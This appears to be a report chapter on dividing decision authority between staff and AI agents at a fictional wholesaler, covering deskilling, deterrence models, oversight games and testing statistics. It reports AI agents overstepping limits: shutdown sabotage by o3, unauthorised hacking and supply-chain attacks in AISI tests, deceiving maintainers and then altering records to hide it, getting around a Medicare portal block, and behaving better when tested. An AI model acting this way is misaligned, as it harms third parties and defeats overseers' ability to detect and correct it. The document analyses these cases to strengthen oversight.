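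Other things changed at the same time. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors also knew whether the software was on. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

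That caution is more persuasive because the detection rate *with* the software in the study's second period was 25.3%, still below the unassisted rate before the software arrived. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without the software, as it did. It is also possible that the doctors lost more skill than the software could make up for.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors found such polyps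 in more examinations while they had the software (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed.

This trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors also went through the phases in a fixed order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect. The section on skill retention in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. It is reasonable to treat skill loss as a real possibility, though nobody yet knows how large or how common it is.

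The Polish result also has a more favourable reading. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it *skill reallocation*, in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

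Which skill a person stops using matters when dividing authority. If the operations manager no longer calculates reorder quantities and spends that time with suppliers, she may get better at her own domain. But she also approves orders above $5,000, and she needs the skill she has stopped practising to judge them.

### The same process across a society

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that ordinary incentives could lead people to permanently lose control of the systems they depend on, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or openly hostile AI.

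Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. As AI systems become more capable than human experts, they replace people first as workers and then as economic decision-makers. AI systems also generate a growing share of culture, some of which may exploit human weaknesses. Governments run by AI could become more effective while leaving citizens fewer ways to take part. Losing influence in one system makes losing it in the others more likely, until institutions no longer serve human interests and people can't reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an existential risk and call for research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

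The comparison with a firm is useful but incomplete, because no one holds residual authority over an entire economy. The operations manager holds it within her firm, so if she notices that the agent has taken over supplier terms, she can take them back. Across an economy, a company that kept people in every decision might lose business to one that didn't, even if the managers of both would have preferred to keep people involved. However, data showing that programmers approve coding agents' commands too readily is weak evidence that humanity is losing control.

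Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind treat technology as the driving force and people as passive. In Jedlička's reading, each change in *Gradual Disempowerment* reinforces the next, and nothing counteracts them. Yet societies have argued over new technologies and organised against them, and their expectations have changed the outcome. The expectation of powerful AI could provoke serious social conflict before such AI exists, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail because customers act on the rumour. Jedlička calls such a break a *social singularity* and expects more branching and reversals than a scenario of steady decline allows.

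Jedlička is right that the account should include resistance, and California's No Robo Bosses Act is a small example of it. The charge that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the outcome as inevitable is less convincing, since Kulveit and colleagues write that people can still avoid it. Jedlička's argument also depends on resistance continuing to work as AI spreads. A strike puts much less pressure on an employer who can replace the workers than on one who needs them. People also find it easier to organise against a visible event, such as a mass dismissal, than against thousands of approvals that each seemed reasonable. Jedlička's branching futures look more likely if resistance comes early, while employers and governments still depend on people. If people wait for an obvious crisis before resisting, the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* becomes harder to answer.

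## Whether agents stay within their domains

Drift can happen without misconduct by the agent, because people themselves give up the decisions. An agent can also make a decision that the firm has reserved for people. Suppose gloves are scarce and the supplier will ship only to customers who agree to pay in 10 days. The wholesaler judges its agent by how often gloves run out, so the agent would score better by agreeing. It might refrain for any of three reasons.

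- *Prevention*: it can't agree, because the ordering service rejects any order with new terms.
- *Training*: it could agree, but its developer trained it to treat limits as binding.
- *Deterrence*: it could agree and would gain, but the firm would probably notice and take ordering away from it.

Prevention is most dependable when the system that carries out the action can check the rule. It fails when the agent finds another way to take the action, which a more capable agent is more likely to do. Some rules are also hard to check. For example, a pricing tool cannot easily detect whether a quote depended on something a customer said in confidence, so a rule against using such information has to rely mainly on training or deterrence.

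Training can carry over to new situations in unexpected ways. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a model trained to write insecure code that also suggested a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. The paper compares training to a contract, since neither can spell out what should happen in every case.

### When overstepping pays

Economists study deterrence with a *repeated game*, in which the same parties keep dealing with each other and their conduct today affects their later payoffs. Suppose holding its domain is worth *v* to the agent in each period, and overstepping once brings an extra gain *g*. The firm notices the overstepping with probability *p*. If the firm notices, it takes the domain away permanently, starting the next period. The agent values a payoff one period away at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

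The rest of the domain's future is worth *v*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). Overstepping puts that amount at risk with probability *p*, so it does not pay if

*g* ≤ *p*δ*v*/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, *v* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the future is worth 9 to the agent, and it expects to lose half of that if it oversteps. The limit is therefore 4.5, so the agent benefits from overstepping if the gain is 5 but not if it is 4. The same limit applies to an agent that plans to overstep in every period.

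| Change from this example | Largest gain the threat can deter |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| The firm always notices | 9.0 |
| The firm notices one time in ten | 0.9 |
| The firm gives the domain back after five periods | 1.8 |
| The agent values the next period at half (δ = 0.5) | 0.5 |

Even certain detection can't deter an agent from an act that gains it more than 9. A firm should not rely on deterrence where a single act could gain the agent more than the domain will ever be worth to it. This is another reason to keep the release of payments behind a block at the bank.

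As an agent becomes more capable, overstepping its domain can become worthwhile even if the rules stay the same. If the possible gain from overstepping starts at 2 and rises by 10% a period as the agent gets better at finding opportunities, it passes the limit of 4.5 after nine periods. The firm could offset this by letting *v* grow just as fast, but it would then have to keep giving the agent more authority to keep it within its domain. A capable agent may also be harder to catch. If *p* fell to 0.2, the limit would drop to 1.8, and even the original gain of 2 would make overstepping worthwhile.

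An agent that expected larger gains later would wait longer before overstepping, because losing its domain early would mean losing those gains too. A clean early record could therefore reflect either this kind of waiting or real respect for the limit.

The probability *p* has to be the probability that someone both notices a breach and acts on it. If stopping the agent would leave the wholesaler unable to order stock for a week, the operations manager might discover an unauthorised order and do nothing about it. The agent's permission also has an end date, 31 January 2027, and an agent that expected no renewal would have nothing to lose by exceeding its permission on the last day.

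### Whether an agent has anything to lose

All of this assumes that the agent values keeping its domain. An ordering agent that starts each task afresh and works only to complete that task may not value having authority next month. If so, its δ is zero, and the threat can't deter it from overstepping its domain for any gain, however small.

It is hard to establish what a language model values, or whether "values" is the right word. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models chose much as economic theory predicts, but they also note that some researchers dispute whether the models' preferences are stable. They conclude that economists can't simply put AI agents into economic models built for people, and add that findings about current language models may not hold for the next ones.

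Some models have behaved as though they had something to lose. Hadfield and Koh mention a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. It may have done this to finish its task rather than to keep running for its own sake. Either motive is a problem for deterrence. The threat of losing authority works only on an agent that cares about the future, and such an agent also has a reason to make *p* smaller by hiding what it did.

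The repeated game probably describes the agent's vendor better. A software company values future sales and can train its agent more carefully to avoid losing them. But a large vendor loses very little when one small wholesaler leaves, so the threat becomes serious only when other customers hear about the incident and might leave as well.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, consider an agent that can submit to oversight but cannot be forced to. At each step, the agent either *plays* (acts on its own) or *asks*, and the overseer simultaneously either *trusts* it or *oversees*.

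| | The overseer trusts | The overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **The agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The overseer may allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The overseer's attention matters in only one of the four cases. Overman and Bayati ruled out any override when the agent plays because they wanted to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

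Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by acting alone where it could have asked, the overseer does not lose. It requires each side's total payoff to split into two parts:

- Agent: Φ + *U*ₐ
- Overseer: Φ + *U*ₒ

Φ is the same for the agent and the overseer. *U*ₐ depends only on the overseer's behavior, and *U*ₒ only on the agent's. Game theorists call this a *potential game*. The guarantee also requires the *ask-burden assumption*, which says that *U*ₒ never falls when the agent stops asking.

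To prove this, suppose the agent gains by switching from asking to playing. The overseer still behaves as before, so *U*ₐ is unchanged, and the whole gain must come from a rise in Φ. The overseer gets that rise too, plus a change in *U*ₒ that can't be negative, so she can't be worse off.

The argument depends mostly on the ask-burden assumption. The wholesaler's earlier prisoner's dilemma, over weekly orders and late payment, is also a potential game. But when the agent switched from bulk to weekly orders, it gained one point and the operations manager lost two, because the shared part of her payoff rose by one and her own part fell by three.

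The assumption fails when the agent's questions help the overseer in ways its payoff doesn't measure. Suppose the operations manager learns from the questions which suppliers are short of cash, and uses this when she negotiates. An agent judged only by stockouts would count each question as a delay, so it would gain by asking fewer. The manager would then lose information she couldn't get any other way.

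A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two sides the same payoff. Overman and Bayati use a shared payoff with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee is then true almost by definition, since neither side can gain unless the other does. The designer also has to specify which actions are unsafe, so the payoff would omit anything missing from the wholesaler's record.

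A weaker result also holds when payoffs are nearly the same. If each side's payoff differs from a common one by at most κ per period, a switch that benefits the agent can make the overseer worse off by no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 40κ when γ is 0.9 and 400κ when it is 0.99, so the result does not rule out a large loss from a small disagreement over a long relationship.

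In their main experiment, Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on office and household tasks with missing instructions. In one task, the agent had to give guests access to a smart lock without knowing for how long. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of the risky points and 2.7% of the safe ones.

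These rates are impressive, but a model played the human. Real people may do far worse, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they let a dangerous command through. In the simulation, whenever the agent asked and the human oversaw, the resulting step was safe, but a tired manager can look at a bad order and approve it. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. The wholesaler has an advantage over the simulated overseer because its ordering service can stop an order whether or not the agent asks.

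### When the overseer might break the bargain

The threat of losing a domain is weaker if the agent might lose it even after behaving well. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each period that the operations manager will take ordering back for an unrelated reason, such as a change of software. The agent should then discount the future by 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) instead of 0.9, and the largest gain from misbehaviour that the threat can outweigh falls from 4.5 to 2.1.

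Federations have the same problem at both levels of government. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (1997 draft, published in 2005 in *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*), De Figueiredo and Weingast ask what stops a central government from taking over its member states, and what stops the states from enjoying the federation's benefits without contributing. Strengthening the centre helps prevent shirking but makes a takeover easier, and weakening it does the reverse.

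In the basic model, each state contributes one unit per period or shirks. The centre catches a shirker with probability *q* and imposes a fine *f*, so contributing is worthwhile if *qf* is at least 1. The centre then returns *x* to each state in public goods such as defence. Because the goods are cheaper to provide together, they are worth θ*x* to each state, with θ above 1.

A state will leave if θ*x* is less than the one unit it puts in. The centre can keep everything once, which brings it one unit per state, but the states then leave and it gets nothing more. If it keeps its promise, it retains 1 − *x* per state in every period, worth (1 − *x*)/(1 − δ) in all. This is at least as much as it would get by breaking the promise only if *x* is no more than δ. With θ = 2 and δ = 0.9, the arrangement can last for any *x* between 0.5 and 0.9. The states therefore have to leave the centre at least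 a tenth of their contributions, or it will have no reason to keep its promise.

Since so many divisions could last, the states need to agree on when the centre has gone too far. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a constitution can provide this agreement by setting the limit in advance, so that the states know when to act together. In the model, the states choose the limit that gets them the full 0.9.

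When leaving is costly for the states, as it would be if the centre might use force, the centre can keep more for itself because the states' alternative is worse. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* applies this argument to Russia and suggests that a centre can become so strong that its members no longer benefit from belonging.

At a firm, this fits relations between people, or between the firm and its vendor, better than relations between a manager and an agent. The wholesaler's record already works a little like a constitution. Any change to the payments row requires the bookkeeper's approval, so she can recognise an encroachment before it becomes routine. In its dealings with the vendor, the wholesaler is like a member state. If nobody on the staff can still order stock by hand, leaving becomes expensive, and the vendor can raise its price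 or change a default with less fear of losing the customer.

The comparison with states does not extend to the power to punish. A state's threat to leave protects its residents, but an agent that could retaliate would endanger the firm. The operations manager should keep the right to withdraw any domain at any time, even though this weakens deterrence. Publishing the usual grounds for withdrawal would restore some of that deterrence, if the agent or its vendor responds to deterrence at all.

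### What agents did in 2026

The fullest public account of agents overstepping is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks in late July. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
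|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless, a kind of concealment that undermines deterrence.

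Nine runs in 43 is not a reliable rate, even for this exercise, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

All three reasons for staying in bounds were also weaker than usual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to test the limits of what the models could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within its limits. That is only part of the explanation, because agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell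 to what extent the agents mistook the real world for part of the exercise.

An agent can also cross a boundary by mistake. In tests by Irregular, a security company, OpenAI models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the simulation. Neither training nor the threat of a penalty would have helped much, since the model was wrong about where the boundary was.

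On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age that its review had found no access to patient records, and that the information accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor and said the agent's visits to three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal.

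This evaluation was closer to office work than AISI's exercise. A purchasing agent that looks up a price and is refused is in much the same position. But TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the evaluation was internal, not a customer's use of a product, and that few technical details are public.

The incident also shows how long detection can take. By TechRadar's dates, OpenAI discovered the access after 54 days and told the Australian government after 84. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it. AISI's security team noticed its agents within about three days, but only because general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. In another case, OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents had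 used public wiki sites as message boards came after journalists had reported on one of the sites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). If specialists take days or weeks to notice, a firm that relies on deterrence should assume a low *p*.

### Ordinary use and conflicting tests

These incidents don't show how often agents leave their domains in ordinary use. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and the testers had removed safeguards that vendors normally include in the models they sell. This is only weakly reassuring, because agents can leave their domains for so long without anyone noticing.

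Newer models may be better trained to respect limits, though the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes its September 2026 model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that on another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

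Independent testers at AISI, however, reported on 28 September that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had (AISI, 2026). Both findings can be true, because an agent may leave a target alone when its instructions forbid it by name and still go through a third party they don't mention. It may also behave better when it recognises a test, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges in its own evaluations.

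A buyer should therefore expect that a model may stay within scope in one domain and overstep in another. A low score for overstepping on coding tasks is only modest evidence that the same model will stay within scope when dealing with suppliers, particularly when the score comes from the company that sells the model.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers a July attack on a platform for sharing AI models. It reports that OpenAI found its agents behaved worst in tests when they had a great deal of time and a task that might be impossible. OpenAI says those agents were also running under reduced safeguards. An impossible task could easily arise at the wholesaler, where an agent told never to run out of gloves can't comply if every approved supplier is out of stock. The agent should be able to finish that task by reporting the shortage,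 and the firm should not count the report against it.

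## Testing, widening and withdrawing an agent's authority

A vendor's test scores can't show the wholesaler whether its agent will stay within the wholesaler's own limits, so the wholesaler has to test that itself. It can run most of the tests in a copy of the ordering system that sends nothing to suppliers.

### Cases on each side of a boundary

The basic test uses two cases that differ in one fact, one just inside the agent's authority and the other just outside it.

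| Boundary | The agent should decide alone | The case should go to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Order limit | Gloves for $4,890 plus $90 delivery | Gloves for $4,890 plus $180 delivery |
| Supplier terms | An order with 30 days to pay | The same order with 10 days to pay |
| Price | Gloves at $57.00 a case | Gloves at $56.90 a case |
| Stock count | A count 23 hours old | A count 25 hours old |
| Substitutes | Another brand of nitrile glove | A latex glove in place of nitrile |

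The left-hand tests are as necessary as the right-hand ones, because an ordering service that sent everything to a person would pass every right-hand test.

The operations manager should enter the cases directly into the systems that enforce the limits before she tries them through the agent. Those systems apply fixed rules, so one attempt per rule is nearly enough. A language model's responses vary, so she should give the agent each case perhaps ten times, worded differently each time. One version could be a long supplier email that mentions the 10-day terms only in its last line. If the agent requests a forbidden order and the service blocks it, no harm follows, but the request is a warning that the agent may also break rules that no software can check.

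Planted cases are deliberately difficult, so the share an agent fails doesn't indicate its ordinary error rate. A random sample of last year's real orders gives a better estimate. The firm may also want to know how likely it is to encounter a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes recalculating an upper limit on that probability during testing, and stopping once the limit falls below a threshold chosen beforehand. This lets the firm look at results as they arrive without invalidating the statistics. In its simplest form, the method requires independent random cases from the same kind of work the agent will later do.

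### Rehearsing a shared decision and a takeover

Rehearsals of cross-domain cases should include people, since people cause many of the delays. In one rehearsal, a fictional offer with 10-day terms could arrive at 2 p.m. and expire at 5 while the bookkeeper is away. Under the wholesaler's rules, the agent should keep to the existing terms and order what it needs. The rehearsal might show that the agent waits for the bookkeeper's answer and orders nothing, or that the operations manager approves an earlier version of the offer. A second rehearsal could simulate every approved supplier running out of gloves, to test whether the agent reports the shortage and stops.

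The firm should also rehearse taking a domain back, so that it finds any problems before it has a reason to distrust the agent. It could suspend the agent's account on an ordinary day and have the staff place that day's orders by hand. If 16 orders are due and each takes 20 minutes, the work will take more than five hours, which one person can manage for a day but not for a month alongside her other duties. The staff may also discover that only the ordering service has a supplier's password, or that a scheduled job keeps sending orders after the suspension.

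### What to count once the agent is working

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a firm should judge oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how much time and effort oversight takes, and whether recovery succeeds, not just by whether there is an approval button. Any single measure can mislead, however.

| Finding | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
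|---|---|---|---|
| People reject few requests | The agent makes good proposals | Nobody reads them | Plant some bad requests |
| No missed referrals come to light | The agent refers what it should | Nobody has looked | Check a random sample of the agent's own decisions |
| Each approval takes several minutes | The reviewer reads closely | She left the window open | Compare her times on planted requests she caught and missed |
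| A person approved every large order | People control large purchases | She always takes the agent's first suggestion | Count how often she changes something |

Suppose the operations manager rejects 3 of 120 requests. The agent may have made three mistakes, all of which she caught, or 12, of which she caught only three. One way to test this is to plant ten bad requests among the real ones. If she catches nine of them, the first explanation is more likely. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recommend periodic checks of this kind because a low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. The manager should know that planted requests will appear, and the ordering service must block any that she approves.

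Asking a reviewer how confident she feels would not be a good substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

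Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. On the successful tasks, they also spent 62% of the time not typing, against 43% on the others. Their keystroke rate didn't differ clearly between the two groups of tasks, so counting keystrokes alone would have revealed little about their attention.

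Planted errors probably don't keep people alert for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants did about as well before encountering a visible failure as afterwards. It is therefore safer to use planted requests to measure alertness than to improve it.

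Missed referrals are the hardest to count because no person saw those cases. The bookkeeper could check a random sample of 30 orders a month from those the agent placed alone. The operations manager would be a worse choice because she might repeat her own oversights. If the bookkeeper found no missed referrals, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% after one month and 3.3% after three.

For large orders, the log should record who suggested the options, who chose among them and what the manager changed. The log still needs some interpretation, since a manager who changes nothing may simply agree with the suggestion.

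Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### How much evidence a wider domain needs

Suppose the firm will widen a domain only if the agent gets fewer than 1% of cases wrong. An agent that errs in exactly 1% of independent cases will get through *N* of them without an error with probability 0.99ᴺ. The firm wants this probability to be at most 5%, so

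*N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 cases without an error. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this formula to criticise rules such as "ten clean approvals."

| Cases without an error | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% describes the test, which an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would pass at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below 1%. Even a good agent that errs once in 1,000 cases has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 and failing. To allow for this, the firm can decide beforehand to test 473 cases and accept one error, which supports the same conclusion.

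Overseers should not restart the count after each error and wait for a clean run. Taneja and Weber's rule resets the count to zero after a rejection. Their formula implies that an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would reach 299 approvals in a row after about 1,900 on average. They treat the number of approvals as a burden, but the rule also lets an agent that isn't good enough pass if it has enough attempts.

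The calculation is also only as reliable as the search for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising harms in medical research, warns that finding no harmful events doesn't prove a treatment safe, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Likewise, a wholesaler's order may be wrong even if nobody complained about it.

### Why a clean record can mislead

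Orders are rarely independent. If the agent places 12 orders a week from one sales forecast, 300 orders are based on only 25 forecasts. In the worst case, the 12 orders from each forecast are either all right or all wrong, so the firm has 25 independent cases and can rule out only error rates above about 11%.

A new model version may behave differently from the one that built the record, so the log should give the model version for every order. The record is also a poor guide when the work changes. For example, tests on ordinary glove sales would reveal little about how well an agent orders gloves during a flu outbreak. Shajari would not count evidence from an earlier version or different work towards wider authority, and adds that evidence of good analysis doesn't show that an agent can safely act alone on that analysis.

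The record also usually comes from a period when a person was reviewing the agent's requests. Taneja and Weber point out that this gives the firm the failure rate with a reviewer, when it needs the rate without one. The firm can fix this by judging the agent's original proposals, before anyone corrects them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) similarly has experts check a pilot sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release without review. The firm then picks the approved rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a set limit.

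Rare, severe losses are the most serious problem because the calculation counts every error equally. If one order in 1,000 commits the wholesaler to a contract that loses $60,000, the expected loss is $60 an order. That is far more than an approval costs, yet the agent has a 74% chance of passing the 299-case test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs 915 clean tests if the harm occurs in 1% of cases, but 92,097 if it occurs in 0.01%.

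No small firm will collect that much evidence. Taneja and Weber suggest that some actions, including deleting things and changing access rights, should always need approval, however clean the agent's record. The wholesaler is stricter about bank details, which its agent may not change even with approval.

### Rules for changing the division

The wholesaler's record expires on 31 January 2027 unless someone renews it. If it expires, the operations manager will have to approve every action, which would add about 24 orders a week to her work. She might renew the record without reading it to avoid that extra work, so she should hold the review at least a week before the expiry date.

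Some events should narrow the agent's authority before the next review. These triggers should be written down in advance, when nobody is too busy to want the agent doing less.

| Trigger | What happens at once | What restores the authority |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Every order above $1,000 needs approval | The agent passes the planted cases again and two weeks of orders look normal |
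| Staff reverse four price changes for one product in a quarter | The price limit for that product falls from 5% to 2% | Someone finds the cause, and the operations manager approves |
| An order gets past the ordering service against the rules | Staff approve every order | Someone fixes the fault and repeats the tests |
| The agent alters or hides a record | It loses all its authority | A new decision by both employees |
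| The reviewer catches fewer than seven of ten planted requests | Her approvals stop counting as evidence for wider authority | She catches at least nine of the next ten |

If the trigger for narrowing an agent's authority is too sensitive, the agent will lose authority through ordinary bad luck. Suppose the agent places 260 orders a quarter and the firm accepts an error rate of 0.5%. If two errors were enough to narrow its authority, an agent with exactly that error rate would lose some authority in 37% of quarters. With a trigger of four errors, this would happen in about 4%. A single severe error should still be enough.

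Widening an agent's authority should face a stricter test than narrowing it, because narrowing a domain unnecessarily usually wastes some hours on approvals, while widening it wrongly can do much more harm. Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, software narrows authority automatically, but widening needs both evidence and a person's recorded approval. *Soei* (2026) proposes something similar for coding agents, including an automatic demotion if a model upgrade worsens a measure. Shajari also suggests a waiting period, so that authority doesn't keep switching back and forth.

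These rules are reasonable, but there is little evidence that they work. Shajari leaves staged widening to future experiments. Weber and Taneja, who work for the software company Pheo, ran a small pilot, but it measured the quality of an AI system's answers, not whether their promotion rules prevent harm. Automatically narrowing an agent's authority also sends more requests to people, who may then read each one less carefully.

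The power to change how authority is divided must stay outside every agent's domain. An agent should not edit the record, choose the test cases, draw the sample, define what counts as an error or decide which exceptions remain in the software's settings. It can suggest a change for a person to adopt, but someone else should count the results that support it.

### Giving people work the agent could do

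Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a firm should perhaps give people some tasks it would otherwise give to an agent, so that those people keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work. They accept that this is slightly inefficient. At the wholesaler, the operations manager could calculate the quantities for 25 orders a quarter before seeing the agent's figures, which would take two and a half hours at six minutes each. Her answers would also give the firm an independent check on the agent.

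Indirect evidence suggests that practice preserves skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Practice predicted their fine control of the aircraft better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. This is a correlation, so it may partly reflect other differences between pilots who fly often and those who don't.

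A smaller study of only 16 pilots, led by Stephen Casner of NASA, found a different pattern. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' manual control stayed strong even if they said they seldom practised, but some mental skills weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. According to Inside Science, Casner's team recommended extra practice in flight or in simulators, and possibly training in how to monitor the automation actively. The mental skills are closer to judging a stock order than manual control is, so the wholesaler has more reason to worry about them.

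Medical studies have tested refresher training more directly. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* reviews retraining in how to resuscitate children. Sessions held at least monthly improved performance in simulations, and even two minutes a month could help. Less frequent sessions had mixed results, but frequent ones cost more and can lead people to drop out. A second review, *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, found that spaced training preserved skill better than a single session, but several of its studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

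None of this shows how often a manager has to calculate reorder quantities to stay good at it. It is also uncertain whether managers need the practice, since Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Two and a half hours a quarter is little enough time to justify on weak evidence, but a day a week would need stronger evidence.

Practice should not count against the person who does it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in flight-data monitoring systems. The operations manager might likewise copy the agent's figures if a wrong guess would appear in her appraisal.

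### A quarterly review at the wholesaler

Suppose the two employees meet on 19 January 2027, twelve days before the record expires. They look at the eleven weeks since 1 November.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Orders the agent placed alone | 260 |
| Sampled orders that should have reached a person | 1 of 60 |
| Requests the operations manager rejected or changed | 6 of 100 |
| Planted bad requests she caught | 6 of 10 |
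| Her median time per approval | 70 seconds in November, 25 seconds in January |
| The 12 largest orders | She changed the supplier or quantity in 2 |
| Price changes that staff reversed | 4 of 410, all for gloves |
| Orders placed on time during the one-day takeover | 14 of 16 |
| Practice orders where her quantity was within 10% of the agent's | 17 of 25 |

The order in the sample, for $6,200 of boxes, went through because the operations manager had raised the box limit to $8,000 before Thanksgiving and never lowered it. One such order in a sample of 60 suggests about four among the 260, but the number could be as high as 20. Knowing the cause lets them search the whole log, where they find six. They remove the exception and give every future exception an end date.

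The planted requests make the six rejections and changes less reassuring. The operations manager caught six of the ten planted requests, and if she caught real mistakes at the same rate, the agent made about ten and four got through. Ten planted requests are too few for a firm estimate, and the number of real mistakes that got through could be anything from one to 17. She took less than 20 seconds to approve each of the four planted requests she missed, all in the week before Christmas. She decides to review requests at a fixed time each morning, and the bookkeeper will also check any order above $10,000. For those orders, the operations manager will name the supplier she would choose before she opens the agent's list.

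The agent's glove prices had followed a competitor's clearance sale. The four reversals set off the trigger, so the limit for gloves has already fallen to 2%. The overseers leave it there until the agent can recognise a clearance price.

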